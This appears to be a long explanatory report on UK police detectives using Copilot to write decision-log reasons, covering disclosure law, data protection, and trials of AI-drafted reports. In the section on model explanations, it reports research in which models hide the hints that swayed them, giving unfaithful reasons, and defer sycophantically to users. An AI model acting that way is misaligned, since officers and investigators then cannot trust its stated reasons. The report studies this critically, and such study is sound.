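The detective's own team and any colleague who takes over read the record first, because they need to know the plan. If Cole goes off duty on Wednesday night, the next detective can see from her entry when to phone Dyer. Her supervisor may read it to decide whether to challenge the plan. In a long or unsolved case, a review team may search the whole file for missed lines of enquiry. Surrey Police and Sussex Police also expect to use policy files to answer questions from victims and their families.

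Prosecutors may read the log for facts that affect a charge. Defence lawyers may see the parts that could help their client. They would be very interested in what Holt first told the ambulance crew.

Other people read the log when something has gone badly wrong. If Dyer killed himself or Holt, a coroner might examine it to help establish how the death happened, and the IOPC might examine whether Cole or her colleagues had failed in their duties. In *Record keeping* (2026), guidance on emergencies published on 2 September, the College of Policing tells commanders to expect their records to feature in complaints and public inquiries, and to record inactivity as well as activity.

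All these readers depend on the entry being an honest account of what the detective thought. If Copilot supplied the reasons after Cole had decided, a coroner could be examining reasons that played no part in her decision.

### How the IOPC has examined risk decisions in Derbyshire

A fatal stabbing in Derbyshire shows how investigators use such records. The IOPC's *Police decisions and actions examined alongside Right Care, Right Person approach* (2026) describes a call from the ambulance service to Derbyshire Constabulary in May 2025. A migrant helpline had reported that an asylum seeker wanted to harm himself and had threatened to stab other people. He was at home and said he had lost his keys and was locked in. The ambulance service planned to visit but had a four-hour wait.

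The police call handler used THRIVE, a risk assessment covering threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement, and decided not to send officers. A supervisor reviewed the decision and closed the log. Soon afterwards, the man left home and killed a member of the public. He pleaded guilty to murder and received a 25-year sentence.

The IOPC compared the incident logs with call transcripts, written statements from both members of staff, and local and national policy. It found no sign of a crime or of conduct that would justify disciplinary proceedings, and identified no wider lessons for the force. The call handler had judged that the man was alone and mentally unwell, that he had threatened nobody in particular, and that the ambulance service was the right agency to visit.

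The IOPC reached that conclusion by judging what the staff knew and did at the time, not by the fact that a man who had threatened to stab people later stabbed someone. The College of Policing likewise holds that an officer whose reasonable decision turns out badly deserves the force's support. That protection depends on an accurate record of what the officer knew.

The investigators in the stabbing case could also check the log against a transcript of what the ambulance service had said, but there is usually no transcript of a detective deciding which suspect to arrest. If the Derbyshire detective did consult Copilot, a saved copy of the exchange might be the closest thing to a transcript of that decision.

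The IOPC also asks whether officers kept their assessments up to date. Its *Recommendation* (2026) to Derbyshire covers suspects released from custody in high-risk cases, and was published on 28 April after an investigation into a death or serious injury. The watchdog wants officers to update the suicide risk plan after every interaction with the suspect, and to speak to the suspect, ideally in person, when extending bail. Supervisors should make sure that someone considers and documents the suspect's welfare. In the invented case, Cole would have to update Dyer's plan after her Thursday phone call, even if he sounded fine.

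In a second *Recommendation* (2026) from the same day, the IOPC asks the force to clarify when officers may remove items that pose an immediate risk to life, including where nobody has committed an offence. This concerns the powers step of the decision model. An officer who is unsure of that power may leave it out of the options, and a reader of the log might never learn why.

### What police must record, keep and reveal

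The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 governs what happens to a log when a case goes to court. Its *Code of Practice* requires police to record relevant information, retain relevant material and reveal it to the prosecutor.

Under the CPS's *Disclosure Manual*, material is relevant if it appears to have some bearing on an offence, a person under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not possibly affect the case. This includes both material that investigators create, such as interview records, and negative results. If the doorbell camera was working and shows nobody leaving Holt's flat, Cole must keep the footage even though she hoped for something else.

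The prosecution will not use most of this material at trial. A disclosure officer examines the unused material and lists it on schedules for the prosecutor, as the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains. The defence usually receives the schedule of non-sensitive items but not the schedule of sensitive ones. Surrey Police and Sussex Police require officers to list every policy file on one or both schedules, so defence lawyers in those counties will often know that a policy file exists before they see any of it.

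The prosecutor then applies a narrower test, and must give the defence any material that "might reasonably be considered capable of" undermining the prosecution's case or assisting the defence's. The prosecutor has to keep reviewing this as the case develops. In Dyer's case, Holt's first account to the ambulance crew would almost certainly meet the test, but the locksmith's finishing time probably would not. The log can therefore be relevant as a whole even if only a few lines of it go to the defence.

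### Whether prompts and AI answers count

Neither the CPS nor the Attorney General, who issues guidelines on disclosure, appears to have published specific guidance on whether an officer's prompts to an AI assistant, or its answers, are relevant material. The CPS chapter on relevance does not mention them, but its general rules probably cover many of them.

If Cole had typed the facts of Dyer's case into Copilot and asked whether to propose bail, her prompt would be material that an investigator had created about a suspect. The CPS also expects investigators to record conversations with experts and colleagues if they are likely to be relevant and no other record exists. An exchange with Copilot about whether to release a suspect serves much the same purpose as those conversations, although Copilot is neither an expert nor a colleague.

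However, the CPS does not generally treat pure opinion or speculation, such as an officer's theory about who committed a crime, as unused material, and it might treat a guess from Copilot the same way. The duty also excludes duplicates and other items with no significance of their own, so it probably would not cover a request to correct the spelling in a paragraph that Cole had already saved. But the facts behind an opinion can be relevant. If Cole told Copilot that Holt had given a third account of her injuries, and left that out of the log, the prompt might be the only record of something Dyer's lawyers were entitled to know.

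An exchange with Copilot could also become relevant later. The CPS regards its own communications with investigators as mostly administrative, but accepts that they may matter if a defendant challenges the conduct of the investigation. The same would seem to apply to Copilot exchanges if the defence argued that a detective had not really made the decisions in the log. Officers in doubt should keep the material, and Kent Police already tells its staff to retain relevant Copilot exchanges for disclosure.

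Others can check how an officer used AI only if a record survives. Thorne, writing in Police Professional, lists questions a defence lawyer might ask, including what information the officer gave the AI system and whether there is a complete record of the interaction. He argues that asking the system afterwards to explain its answer would not replace a missing record, because it may generate a new explanation.

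The government plans to amend the code, but mainly to cover a different use of AI. The changes it announced in July 2026 would confirm that disclosure officers can use technology to find relevant material among possibly millions of documents. The government declined to make prosecutors certify in each Crown Court case that any AI tool had been properly configured and competently operated, according to *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Peters & Peters. The firm asks what the defence could request, and from whom, if it suspected that the prosecution's AI had missed something.

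A detective's own exchanges with Copilot raise a simpler problem, which a sentence in the amended code could settle. Until then, disclosure officers have to apply the general definition themselves, and they can do so only if they know the exchanges exist. Nobody has reported whether the Derbyshire detective told a disclosure officer about any of the alleged Copilot use.

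## What changes when an AI assistant writes the reasons

If Copilot writes the reasons in a decision log, the entry may still describe the case correctly, but a reader cannot be sure that it describes the detective's thinking. How reliable the log is as a record of that thinking depends on what the detective asked Copilot to do.

### From prompt to finished paragraph

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model, usually a question or an instruction. An assistant such as Copilot turns it into an answer roughly like this:

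1. The software gathers everything the model will work from: the prompt, earlier messages in the conversation, standing instructions from the provider and the text of any attached documents.
2. Some versions also search the web or an organisation's files and add passages that look relevant. This makes hallucinations less likely but does not rule them out, as Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, explain, partly because the search can miss the right document.
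3. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is.
4. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Many recent models write out some working before they start on the answer.

The model has learned from a large amount of text, including many official explanations, so it can put "necessary and proportionate" in the right place whether or not anyone has considered what is necessary in the case. If the prompt names the decision, the model will most likely write reasons in favour of it.

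The log is supposed to show that the officer weighed the facts. When a model writes the reasons, the officer may have done no more than type one line, even if the model weighed the facts in the prompt rather well. Current models can work through hard legal and practical problems at length.

### A one-line prompt in the Dyer case

In the invented bail case, Detective Sergeant Cole proposes to bail Paul Dyer, whom police arrested on suspicion of assaulting Karen Holt. Suppose that Cole skips her careful entry and types, "Write log reasons for bailing a man arrested for assaulting his ex, to live at his brother's, no contact." The reply below is also invented, but an assistant could plausibly produce it:

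> Police arrested the suspect for assaulting his former partner. I assess the risk of further violence towards her as medium. The suspect has a stable address with his brother, well away from the victim's home. He has complied with bail conditions in the past and cooperated with officers in custody. There are no concerns about his welfare. The victim supports the proposed conditions. I considered keeping him in custody but concluded that further detention would be disproportionate. The conditions are enough to manage the risk.

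A busy supervisor might well approve this. The table marks a claim as known if it was in the prompt, inferred if it could reasonably follow from the prompt, and invented if it had no basis in the prompt.

| Claim | Status | What Cole's file shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Police arrested him for assaulting his former partner | Known | True |
| 2. There is a risk of further violence | Inferred | True |
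| 3. The risk is medium | Invented | Cole thought violence likely without restrictions, and possibly very serious |
| 4. His brother's address is stable | Inferred | The brother will take him in, but the file says nothing about how stable the arrangement is |
| 5. The address is well away from hers | Invented | True: it is 12 miles away |
| 6. He has complied with bail before | Invented | False: he has never been on bail |
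| 7. He cooperated in custody | Invented | Nothing either way |
| 8. There are no concerns about his welfare | Invented | He told the nurse that he considered suicide last year |
| 9. The victim supports the conditions | Invented | Nearly true: she also wanted a new lock |
| 10. Cole considered keeping him in custody | Invented | Only Cole knows |
| 11. More detention would be disproportionate | Invented | Cole's reason was that she could collect the footage without him in custody |
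| 12. The conditions are sufficient | Inferred | Cole thought they might not stop a determined attack |

Eight of the 12 claims are invented. A couple of those happen to be true or nearly true, which makes the others harder to spot. The claim about Dyer's welfare could do harm, because a colleague who believed it might not phone him in the morning.

The reply also leaves out the threat that Holt reported, the two earlier police visits and the fact that she first said she fell.

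Cole would get a much better draft if she supplied her notes, and a good current model might leave gaps for her to fill instead of guessing. But even a careful draft could include a sentence like "I considered keeping him in custody", and nothing in the file would show whether she had considered it.

### Illustration: the time it takes to check

Suppose Copilot saves Cole 20 minutes of writing and each of the 12 claims takes 2 minutes to verify. (These figures are made up.) Checking takes 12 × 2 = 24 minutes, so she loses 4 minutes overall. She would break even with 10 claims, or if each check took 1 minute 40 seconds.

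Cole knows the case, so she could strike out the claim about past bail in seconds. A supervisor who didn't know the case would need longer, and might have to phone the brother. The easiest way to keep the full 20 minutes is not to check at all, which is tempting at the end of a long shift.

Simon Thorne, the computing lecturer who wrote in Police Professional about checking AI-written documents, would probably not regard the 24 minutes as wasted even if every claim turned out to be right. He starts from the principle that people should be able to establish where any piece of evidence came from, how the police obtained it and why anyone should believe it. A language model does not establish that a statement is true before producing it, so a person has to check it afterwards. For Thorne, checking serves both to correct the text and to make sure that someone can answer for it.

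Thorne is writing about evidence, and his test is harder to apply to reasons. Cole can cite a map for the distance to the brother's house, but she is the only source for her reasons for choosing bail.

### What the officer asks for

Using AI only to correct prose does the least damage to the record. If Cole writes the entry and asks Copilot to fix the spelling, the reasons are still hers, and anyone who has both versions can confirm it. She should still read the result. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives Copilot as an example of a tool for summarising incident reports and warns that generative AI can push the tone of a text towards extremes. Copilot might change "Holt was frightened" to "Holt was terrified", which would overstate what Cole saw.

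Cole might instead type rough notes, such as "footage is all we're waiting for, don't need him in custody for that", and ask Copilot to draft a full entry from them. The entry can be good evidence of her thinking if she keeps the notes, because a reader can trace each reason back to them. Otherwise, nobody else can tell her reasons from anything the software added.

Asking Copilot to propose a decision is a bigger step. Cole can still keep an honest log if she records that she asked, what answer she got and why she agreed with it. If she leaves that out, readers will assume she compared the options herself. This use also puts Holt at the most risk, because a bad suggestion could lead to Dyer's release without proper protection for Holt.

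Asking Copilot to justify a decision already made may not put Holt in any more danger, but it does the most damage to the log. The entry will give good reasons for bail, but they may have nothing to do with why Cole chose it. Perhaps she was short of staff, or had assumed that a magistrate would refuse more time. Recording that would embarrass her, but a coroner could then learn what happened.

According to TechSpot, the Derbyshire detective allegedly used Copilot to "justify decisions". That could mean having it turn the detective's own notes into full sentences, or getting it to supply reasons the detective never had. The IOPC would have good grounds to treat these uses very differently.

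### Whether a model's reasons explain its answer

An officer who asks Copilot what to do will usually get reasons along with the answer. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss what influenced the model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes reasons detached from the decision as a "fabricated paper trail", a phrase that could also describe a decision log whose stated reasons were not the ones behind the decision.

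In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with various hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether it had acknowledged the hint in its written working.

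The models switched in 10,276 cases, and their working acknowledged the hint in about 70 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across models. It was lower when the hint was the professor's opinion (54 per cent) or the supposed earlier answer (36 per cent).

In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5 per cent of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6 per cent of the time. This matters for a decision log because an officer would normally copy the answer and ignore the working. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt told them to select one option, so the gap may exist because a short answer has little room for how they got there.

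The numbers also depend a good deal on the method. Young reports that an earlier test by Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young got 75 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because Young's hints were more obvious. Neither test used Copilot or anything like a bail decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no planted hints. Models trained to think at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

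*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that one model can respond to the same prompt with different answers and different explanations. An investigator who later retyped a detective's prompt might therefore get reasons that the detective never saw.

More faithful models would make it safer to ask for advice, because officers could see what it was based on. But they wouldn't fix an entry that Cole requested after making up her mind, because the reasons in it wouldn't be hers even if Copilot explained perfectly how it arrived at them.

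### Agreement and deference

Models also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. Young cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers users suggested. In Young's own tests, the professor's opinion was one of the two most effective hints.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) comes closer to detective work because it examines AI judges that can inspect the evidence themselves. A false claim about the result of an earlier screening could still change their verdict. A detective who typed "I think it was the husband" before asking for a review of the statements might therefore get a review that favoured that conclusion, even if the detective attached every statement.

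Cole's one-line prompt could mislead her even if the software were not sycophantic. She asked for reasons to bail Dyer, and the software supplied them. If she asked for reasons to keep him in custody, it would probably produce an equally polished paragraph. She could request both in a minute, and if they were equally convincing, she would know that neither had settled the matter.

People often defer to software. When they rely on automated output too much and discount information that contradicts it, this is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

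*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research that includes studies of doctors, whose judgements about risk are perhaps the closest to a detective's. Wrong advice from clinical software led doctors to make mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. People also overlook problems that software does not flag, as Cole might overlook the lock on Holt's door. Adding an explanation can increase over-reliance, but it helps when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

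*Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the advice among the methods that reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment with military cadets and members of the public, used that order to measure deference. Participants classified an aircraft, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed their answer. A detective could do something similar by entering a decision in the log and locking it before consulting Copilot, so that any change of mind would be visible.

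None of these experiments put a detective in charge of a real case. A detective who may have to face a coroner has more reason to be careful than a volunteer in a study, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability. Detectives are also busy, and PROBabLE Futures calls human oversight a "fragile safeguard" that depends on workload and system design as well as the person. At its policing workshop, one participant asked which human should be in the loop, and when. For a decision log, the obvious answer is that the officer whose name is on the entry should review it before the decision takes effect.

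### Trials of AI-written police reports

There is more direct evidence about police reports than about decision logs. The best-known trial, reported in *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), tested Axon's Draft One with 85 officers in a patrol division in Manchester, New Hampshire. The trial was randomised, with a plan registered in advance, and found that the software did not make report writing faster.

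Adams, a former officer, had expected Draft One to save time, according to Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* He was less convinced by a Colorado police department's testimonial in Axon's advertising, which credited Draft One with cutting writing time by 82 per cent, based on officers' own estimates. Police in Anchorage had also hoped for large savings but did not find them in a three-month trial, according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024).

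Those trials used 2024 software and are now mainly of historical interest. A British pilot followed at Hertfordshire Constabulary, where a tool called ADA drafted witness statements and other documents from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that the first version added an expected 18.5 minutes of work per incident. The tool produced a draft in a few minutes, but officers then had to check and edit it.

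ADA's error log contains some convincing inventions. One draft called a man "tall" with "a stocky build" when the victim had not described him. Another said the weather was clear and nothing had blocked the witness's view. A court would want those details, but the witness had not given them. Such errors became less common during the pilot. Catching them depended partly on whether the interviewer remembered what the witness had said.

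Some of ADA's changes were subtler. In one case, an officer's statement said a man knocked the phone out of a woman's hand during a 999 call. In the AI version, from the same interview, he took the phone and disconnected the call. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird doubted that an officer under time pressure would check such a detail.

During the pilot, some officers could give victims more attention because they no longer had to take notes, and an officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings. Experienced officers still wrote better statements than ADA did. A revised version of ADA was ready for its first trials by the time the evaluation was published.

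A more recent American experiment tested quality instead of speed. Adams et al. asked 92 supervisors, who had an average of almost 22 years' experience approving reports, to rate 80 reports without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, officers had drafted 20 of them with Draft One. The supervisors identified the AI-assisted reports no better than chance. They rated those reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th to about the 36th percentile, but there was no clear difference in overall quality.

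The accuracy result is suggestive but not conclusive. Although it was statistically significant (p = 0.038), accuracy was one of several qualities the supervisors rated, and testing several things makes a chance finding more likely. However, the AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six measures.

More worryingly, the supervisors approved about 22 per cent of the reports in each group, so the lower accuracy ratings made no difference to approval. These figures count against the ACLU's reading of the study as a sign that AI does not fool experienced police managers.

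Some evidence favours the technology. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a double-blind comparison of 113 pairs of reports, in which those written with AI help scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97). However, the developers evaluated their own system, and a report that uses the right terms can still get the facts wrong.

Better British evidence may be on the way. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI assistants for policing* (2026) sets out a plan to examine how forces use an assistant called CoPA, what effects it has and whether it is worth the cost.

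Decision logs would probably be harder to supervise than any of these reports, since a supervisor has no recording to check them against.

### What better accuracy would fix

Supporters of AI can fairly answer much of this by pointing out that current models are far more accurate than the software in the Manchester and Hertfordshire trials and are still improving quickly. If an assistant could read Cole's whole file and almost never make a mistake, most of the invented claims in the Dyer example would disappear and checking would take much less time.

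Human records are not a very high standard either. Detectives often write log entries after the event, sometimes at the end of a shift, and they have good reason to make themselves look careful. Many police reports sound alike because officers reuse stock wording and change little more than the names and dates, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell. If Cole's usual entry is a pasted paragraph about proportionality, a paragraph from Copilot that dealt with the facts might be an improvement.

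An assistant could also raise options that an officer had missed. A newly promoted sergeant might not think of a civil protection order for Holt, but a model given the facts would probably suggest one. Humberside Police has tested Cecil, an assistant that gives officers procedural advice, and the results suggested it could save more than 23,000 officer hours a year, according to BetaNews' *UK police trial AI system to support frontline officers with procedural advice*. Officers get this kind of advice before they make a decision, and they can check it against the law or the force's policy.

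These are strong arguments for letting detectives consult AI, but weaker ones for letting it write the reasons, because some objections to that have little to do with accuracy.

The main issue is authorship. Even if a model described every fact in Dyer's case correctly and made the best possible argument for bail, the entry would not show what Cole thought. An entry she wrote herself, even a self-serving one, is at least her own account. An investigator can ask her what she meant by a phrase, compare it with what she told colleagues and perhaps show that her account is untrue. If Copilot chose the phrase, she may not know why it is there.

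In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) makes a related case for the value of authorship in American police reports, which are often the only official record of an incident. The Jotwell reviewer finds this case compelling, while accepting that officers already rely on stock wording. Writing also has some practical use for a detective, because she may notice that she cannot explain in her own words why Holt will be safe.

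Memory makes the problem worse. *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, by the psychologists Milne et al., describes memory as something that people reconstruct and that information they meet after an event can distort. The paper is about witnesses, but a detective's memory presumably works the same way. If Cole read persuasive reasons on Wednesday and an investigator interviewed her a year later, she might sincerely remember them as her own.

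Cole would also remain accountable if the software were more accurate. If Dyer attacks Holt, Cole has to answer for the decision, and saying that Copilot wrote part of the reasons is a weak answer. More accurate software could even lead her to check its work less carefully, since people have little reason to look hard for errors they rarely find.

An officer can still write an honest log with AI help. Participants in the PROBabLE Futures workshop preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished narratives when they used AI to summarise video, partly because readers are less likely to build a story around plain points. The same approach would suit a decision log. Cole could type five or six rough points before she opened Copilot, then have it tidy the wording and keep both versions.

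AI tools do not always keep the original draft. In Draft One, it disappears when the officer closes the window, according to EFF, an American digital rights group, so nobody can later compare it with the finished report. With ADA, Hertfordshire instead treated every version as something to disclose. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that this would give an officer at least three more documents to report to the CPS, and to redact and supply on request.

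## What happens to case information entered into Copilot

One allegation against the Derbyshire detective is that sensitive case information went into Copilot. Where it would have ended up depends on the version of Copilot, and no report has established which one the detective allegedly used. During the period under investigation, Microsoft offered three main versions: a consumer app open to anyone, a chat service for organisations, and the full Microsoft 365 version, which can also search an organisation's own files.

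A victim's statement entered into either business version of Copilot would probably have stayed in systems that Microsoft ran for the force under contract. If it was entered into the consumer app, Microsoft could have kept it for its own purposes and might have used it to train AI models.

In the invented bail case, suppose that Detective Sergeant Cole pastes Karen Holt's witness statement into Copilot and types, "Summarise Karen Holt's statement."

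### The consumer version

Microsoft replaced the consumer app on 18 August 2026, about two months after the period under investigation ended, so the older terms are the relevant ones for the detective's case. Under those terms, Microsoft kept conversations for 18 months by default and used them for training unless the user had opted out, was not signed in or belonged to another exempt group.

Microsoft removed names, addresses and other identifying details before training, so Holt's name should never have reached a model. Her account of the assault could have, though, and someone who knew her might recognise it. A stranger would be very unlikely to see it in an answer, because models learn general patterns and rarely repeat a passage that appeared only once in their training data.

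In what looks like an earlier version of its privacy FAQ, Microsoft ruled out training on the contents of uploaded files, but the later wording lists files among the data it uses for training. If Cole had attached the statement instead of pasting it, whether Microsoft could train on it might depend on the date of the upload.

People could also have read the information. Microsoft allowed staff to review some conversations to improve the product or investigate suspected breaches of its rules, and outside research organisations helped with some reviews. The company advised users not to enter confidential information they would not want it to use in these ways.

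Cole could reread or delete the conversation, but Derbyshire Constabulary could not search a personal account with its own tools. Investigators would have to get the conversation from Cole, a device or Microsoft. They might also be too late, because a conversation from May 2025 would have expired in November 2026 under the 18-month default. Users also have until 31 December 2026 to sign in to the new app if they want to keep their older chats. No report suggests that the detective used a personal account, but if the detective did, some of the evidence may already be gone.

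Microsoft does not use prompts, responses or files from the new consumer app to train its foundation models, the large general models behind products like Copilot. Holt's statement would still be in a personal account that the force does not control.

### The business chat version

Every member of staff at Kent Police has the business chat version, which comes with the force's standard Microsoft licence. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes how it handles a prompt:

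1. The prompt goes to software that coordinates the request and runs safety checks.
2. If the organisation allows web search, Copilot may send a short query to Bing, Microsoft's search engine.
3. A language model writes the answer.
4. Copilot saves the prompt and the answer in Exchange, the organisation's email system, before the user sees anything.
5. After more safety checks, the answer appears on the screen.

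Microsoft does not train its foundation models on any of this data, which it handles on the force's behalf as a "processor". If Cole attached the statement as a file, Copilot would also put a copy in her OneDrive, where she stores her work files. That copy could easily outlast the conversation, and she might forget it was there.

Case information is most exposed when Copilot searches Bing. Microsoft removes anything that identifies the user or the organisation and normally sends only a few words, but those words can come from the prompt. In Microsoft's example, a user considering buying a firm called Fabrikam asks about its finances, and Copilot searches for "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Cole's request could presumably send Holt's name to Bing in the same way. Copilot can also send a very short prompt in full. Once a query reaches Bing, Microsoft stops acting as the force's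 data processor and handles the query under separate terms.

Kent Police's assurance that prompts stay inside its secure systems is slightly overstated, because in the same procedure the force describes the chat version as drawing on the public web. A few words from a prompt could reach Bing unless the force has blocked this.

### The full Microsoft 365 version

The full version can search any emails, documents and Teams chats that the user already has permission to open. Cole could ask, "What did the victim say about the key?" and Copilot might retrieve Holt's statement. It would then process the whole statement, even though she had typed nothing sensitive. Derbyshire reportedly banned entering sensitive material, but it is unclear whether the full rules also covered material that Copilot retrieved.

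The risk depends on where officers keep their files. At Kent Police, neither business version of Copilot can reach the main police databases, so it would find Holt's statement only if somebody had saved a copy in Microsoft 365. An answer about Holt might also include details about someone else if Cole still had access to a folder from an investigation she had left two years earlier.

Microsoft stores each prompt and response, along with citations to the material used in the answer, and does not use them for training. Investigators could use these records to see what the detective typed and which documents Copilot relied on. These details come from 2024 guidance. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, an update on 18 August 2026 gave much the same description of the stored history and administrators' ability to search it.

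It may not have been obvious to an officer which version was open. The business chat version displays a green shield. In August, Fortune (2026) described an app that merges the consumer and work products and uses a colour to show which account is active. Microsoft keeps work and personal data separate in that app, but an officer signed in to the wrong account could still paste a statement into it.

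### Whether the data leaves the country

Microsoft's commitments on where it stores prompts and responses cover the UK for both business versions of Copilot. However, it may process requests from customers outside the EU in other regions when its nearest data centres are busy. Microsoft announced that it would give UK customers the option of having Copilot requests processed within the country by the end of 2025. Derbyshire approved Copilot in May 2025, so if its officers used a business version, their prompts could have been processed abroad for the first several months.

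Where Copilot processes case information can also depend on who supplies the model. Copilot can use Anthropic's models, which Microsoft turns off by default for UK customers and excludes from its commitments to process data within a country. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that, since 24 July 2026, some requests can also run on computers operated by OpenAI instead of Microsoft. This change came a month after the force referred the detective, so it should not affect the alleged conduct, but it shows how quickly a force's assessment of Copilot can go out of date.

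### What the Data Protection Act requires

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 governs how the police handle personal data when they investigate crime. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to use the data. In a police force, that is the chief constable.

The police need a lawful purpose to handle data, which in most cases means that handling it must be necessary for a policing task. Summarising Holt's statement would help Cole investigate an assault, so the purpose is probably lawful. It is more doubtful that she needed Copilot for this, since she could have read the statement herself. The police can generally use sensitive data, including information about health, only if doing so is strictly necessary. Details of Holt's injuries and Paul Dyer's account of having considered suicide would both count as sensitive.

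The Act also requires appropriate security. A force has to consider who could see the data, how it might leak and how much harm a leak would do, so a witness's new address needs more protection than a list of stolen bicycles.

Automated systems must keep logs of certain actions, such as consulting, altering or disclosing personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must show the date and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. They also had to record the justification until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that requirement. The requirement was unlikely to catch dishonest officers, because they probably wouldn't have entered their real reason.

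A force that uses an outside company to process data needs a written contract requiring the company to follow the force's instructions. Microsoft offers such a contract for both business versions and promises not to use customers' data "except as you instruct". It makes no such promise to the force for the consumer app. If Cole used that app, Microsoft would decide for itself what to do with Holt's statement, within the terms Cole had accepted as a private customer.

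Sending data abroad is lawful only under certain conditions, including adequate protection in the other country. The 2025 Act made it clearer that police can send data to an overseas processor working for them under a proper contract. That makes cloud services easier to justify, but a force still has to know roughly where the data goes.

If a data leak puts people at risk, the force normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. It may also have to tell the people affected if the risk is high. No report so far says whether Derbyshire Constabulary treated the alleged conduct as a data breach or contacted any victims.

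### A broken rule, a breach of the Act and a crime

An officer can break a force's rules on Copilot without the force breaching the Act, and only some breaches involve a crime. Section 170 of the Act makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent. The offence carries a fine but no prison sentence. An officer has a defence if the disclosure was necessary to prevent or detect crime, or if they reasonably believed the controller would have consented.

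The table gives a rough idea of how this might work for Cole. The first three rows assume Derbyshire's reported terms.

| What happens | Force policy | The Act | Section 170 offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole pastes Holt's statement into a business version to help the investigation | Broken | Possibly no breach, if the contract and security are sound | Unlikely |
| She pastes it into her personal Copilot account for the same reason | Broken | Probably breached | Possible, if she knew the force would not consent or was reckless about it |
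| She looks up a neighbour's police record out of curiosity and asks Copilot about it | Broken | Breached | Quite likely |
| Another force allows case data in Copilot without assessing the risks, and its officers follow the rules | Not broken | Possibly breached by the force | None |

In the second row, the ban would make it hard for Cole to argue that she thought the chief constable would have agreed. In the first row, she might argue that she had disclosed nothing to anyone, because Microsoft was handling the data for the force. That argument seems reasonable, though a court could disagree. She would still have broken the force's rule, and a misconduct investigation could treat that as a failure to respect confidentiality, one of the professional standards for officers.

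TechSpot's account of the detective's case mentions no suspected offence, and the allegation about case information fits more than one row of the table. Derbyshire has not always clearly recorded why it did or didn't open a criminal investigation in such cases. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, examined 40 of the force's complaint and conduct files and found six with allegations of police criminality, including possible offences under the Data Protection Act and the Computer Misuse Act. The force had criminally investigated only one of the six and had recorded no reason for not investigating the other five. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, but the inspectors could not tell.

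The data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not appear to have published guidance on police use of AI assistants or announced any action over the Derbyshire case. The closest document is the ICO's (2024) draft assessment of the new data protection risks of switching on the full version of Copilot for its own use. The ICO had already assessed Microsoft 365 as a whole and evidently did not think that was enough. The draft contains no direct guidance on what a police force should do, but Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires forces to carry out their own assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. Whether Derbyshire did one for Copilot is not public.

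### What the records could show

An audit log is an automatic record of who used a computer system, when and for what. Microsoft keeps one for Copilot in any organisation that has auditing switched on. Each entry shows that a conversation took place and which files it involved, but not the wording, according to CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026), a technical guide to Purview, Microsoft's tool for searching such records.

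By default, Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days. Derbyshire referred the detective on 23 June 2026, so entries from before 25 December 2025 would already have been deleted unless the force had chosen to keep the logs for longer or had saved a copy during its internal review. Those entries cover roughly the first seven months of the period under investigation.

The text of the conversations may have lasted longer. Copilot Chat and most other Copilot tools save prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*. The organisation can set how long to keep them, but Copilot has a separate setting that existing rules do not cover, so a force could have preserved its emails and overlooked its prompts.

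At Kent Police, officers can see their Copilot chats for 60 days, but their prompt history is kept for as long as their emails. Authorised staff can read that history through Purview when needed, such as for a misconduct investigation.

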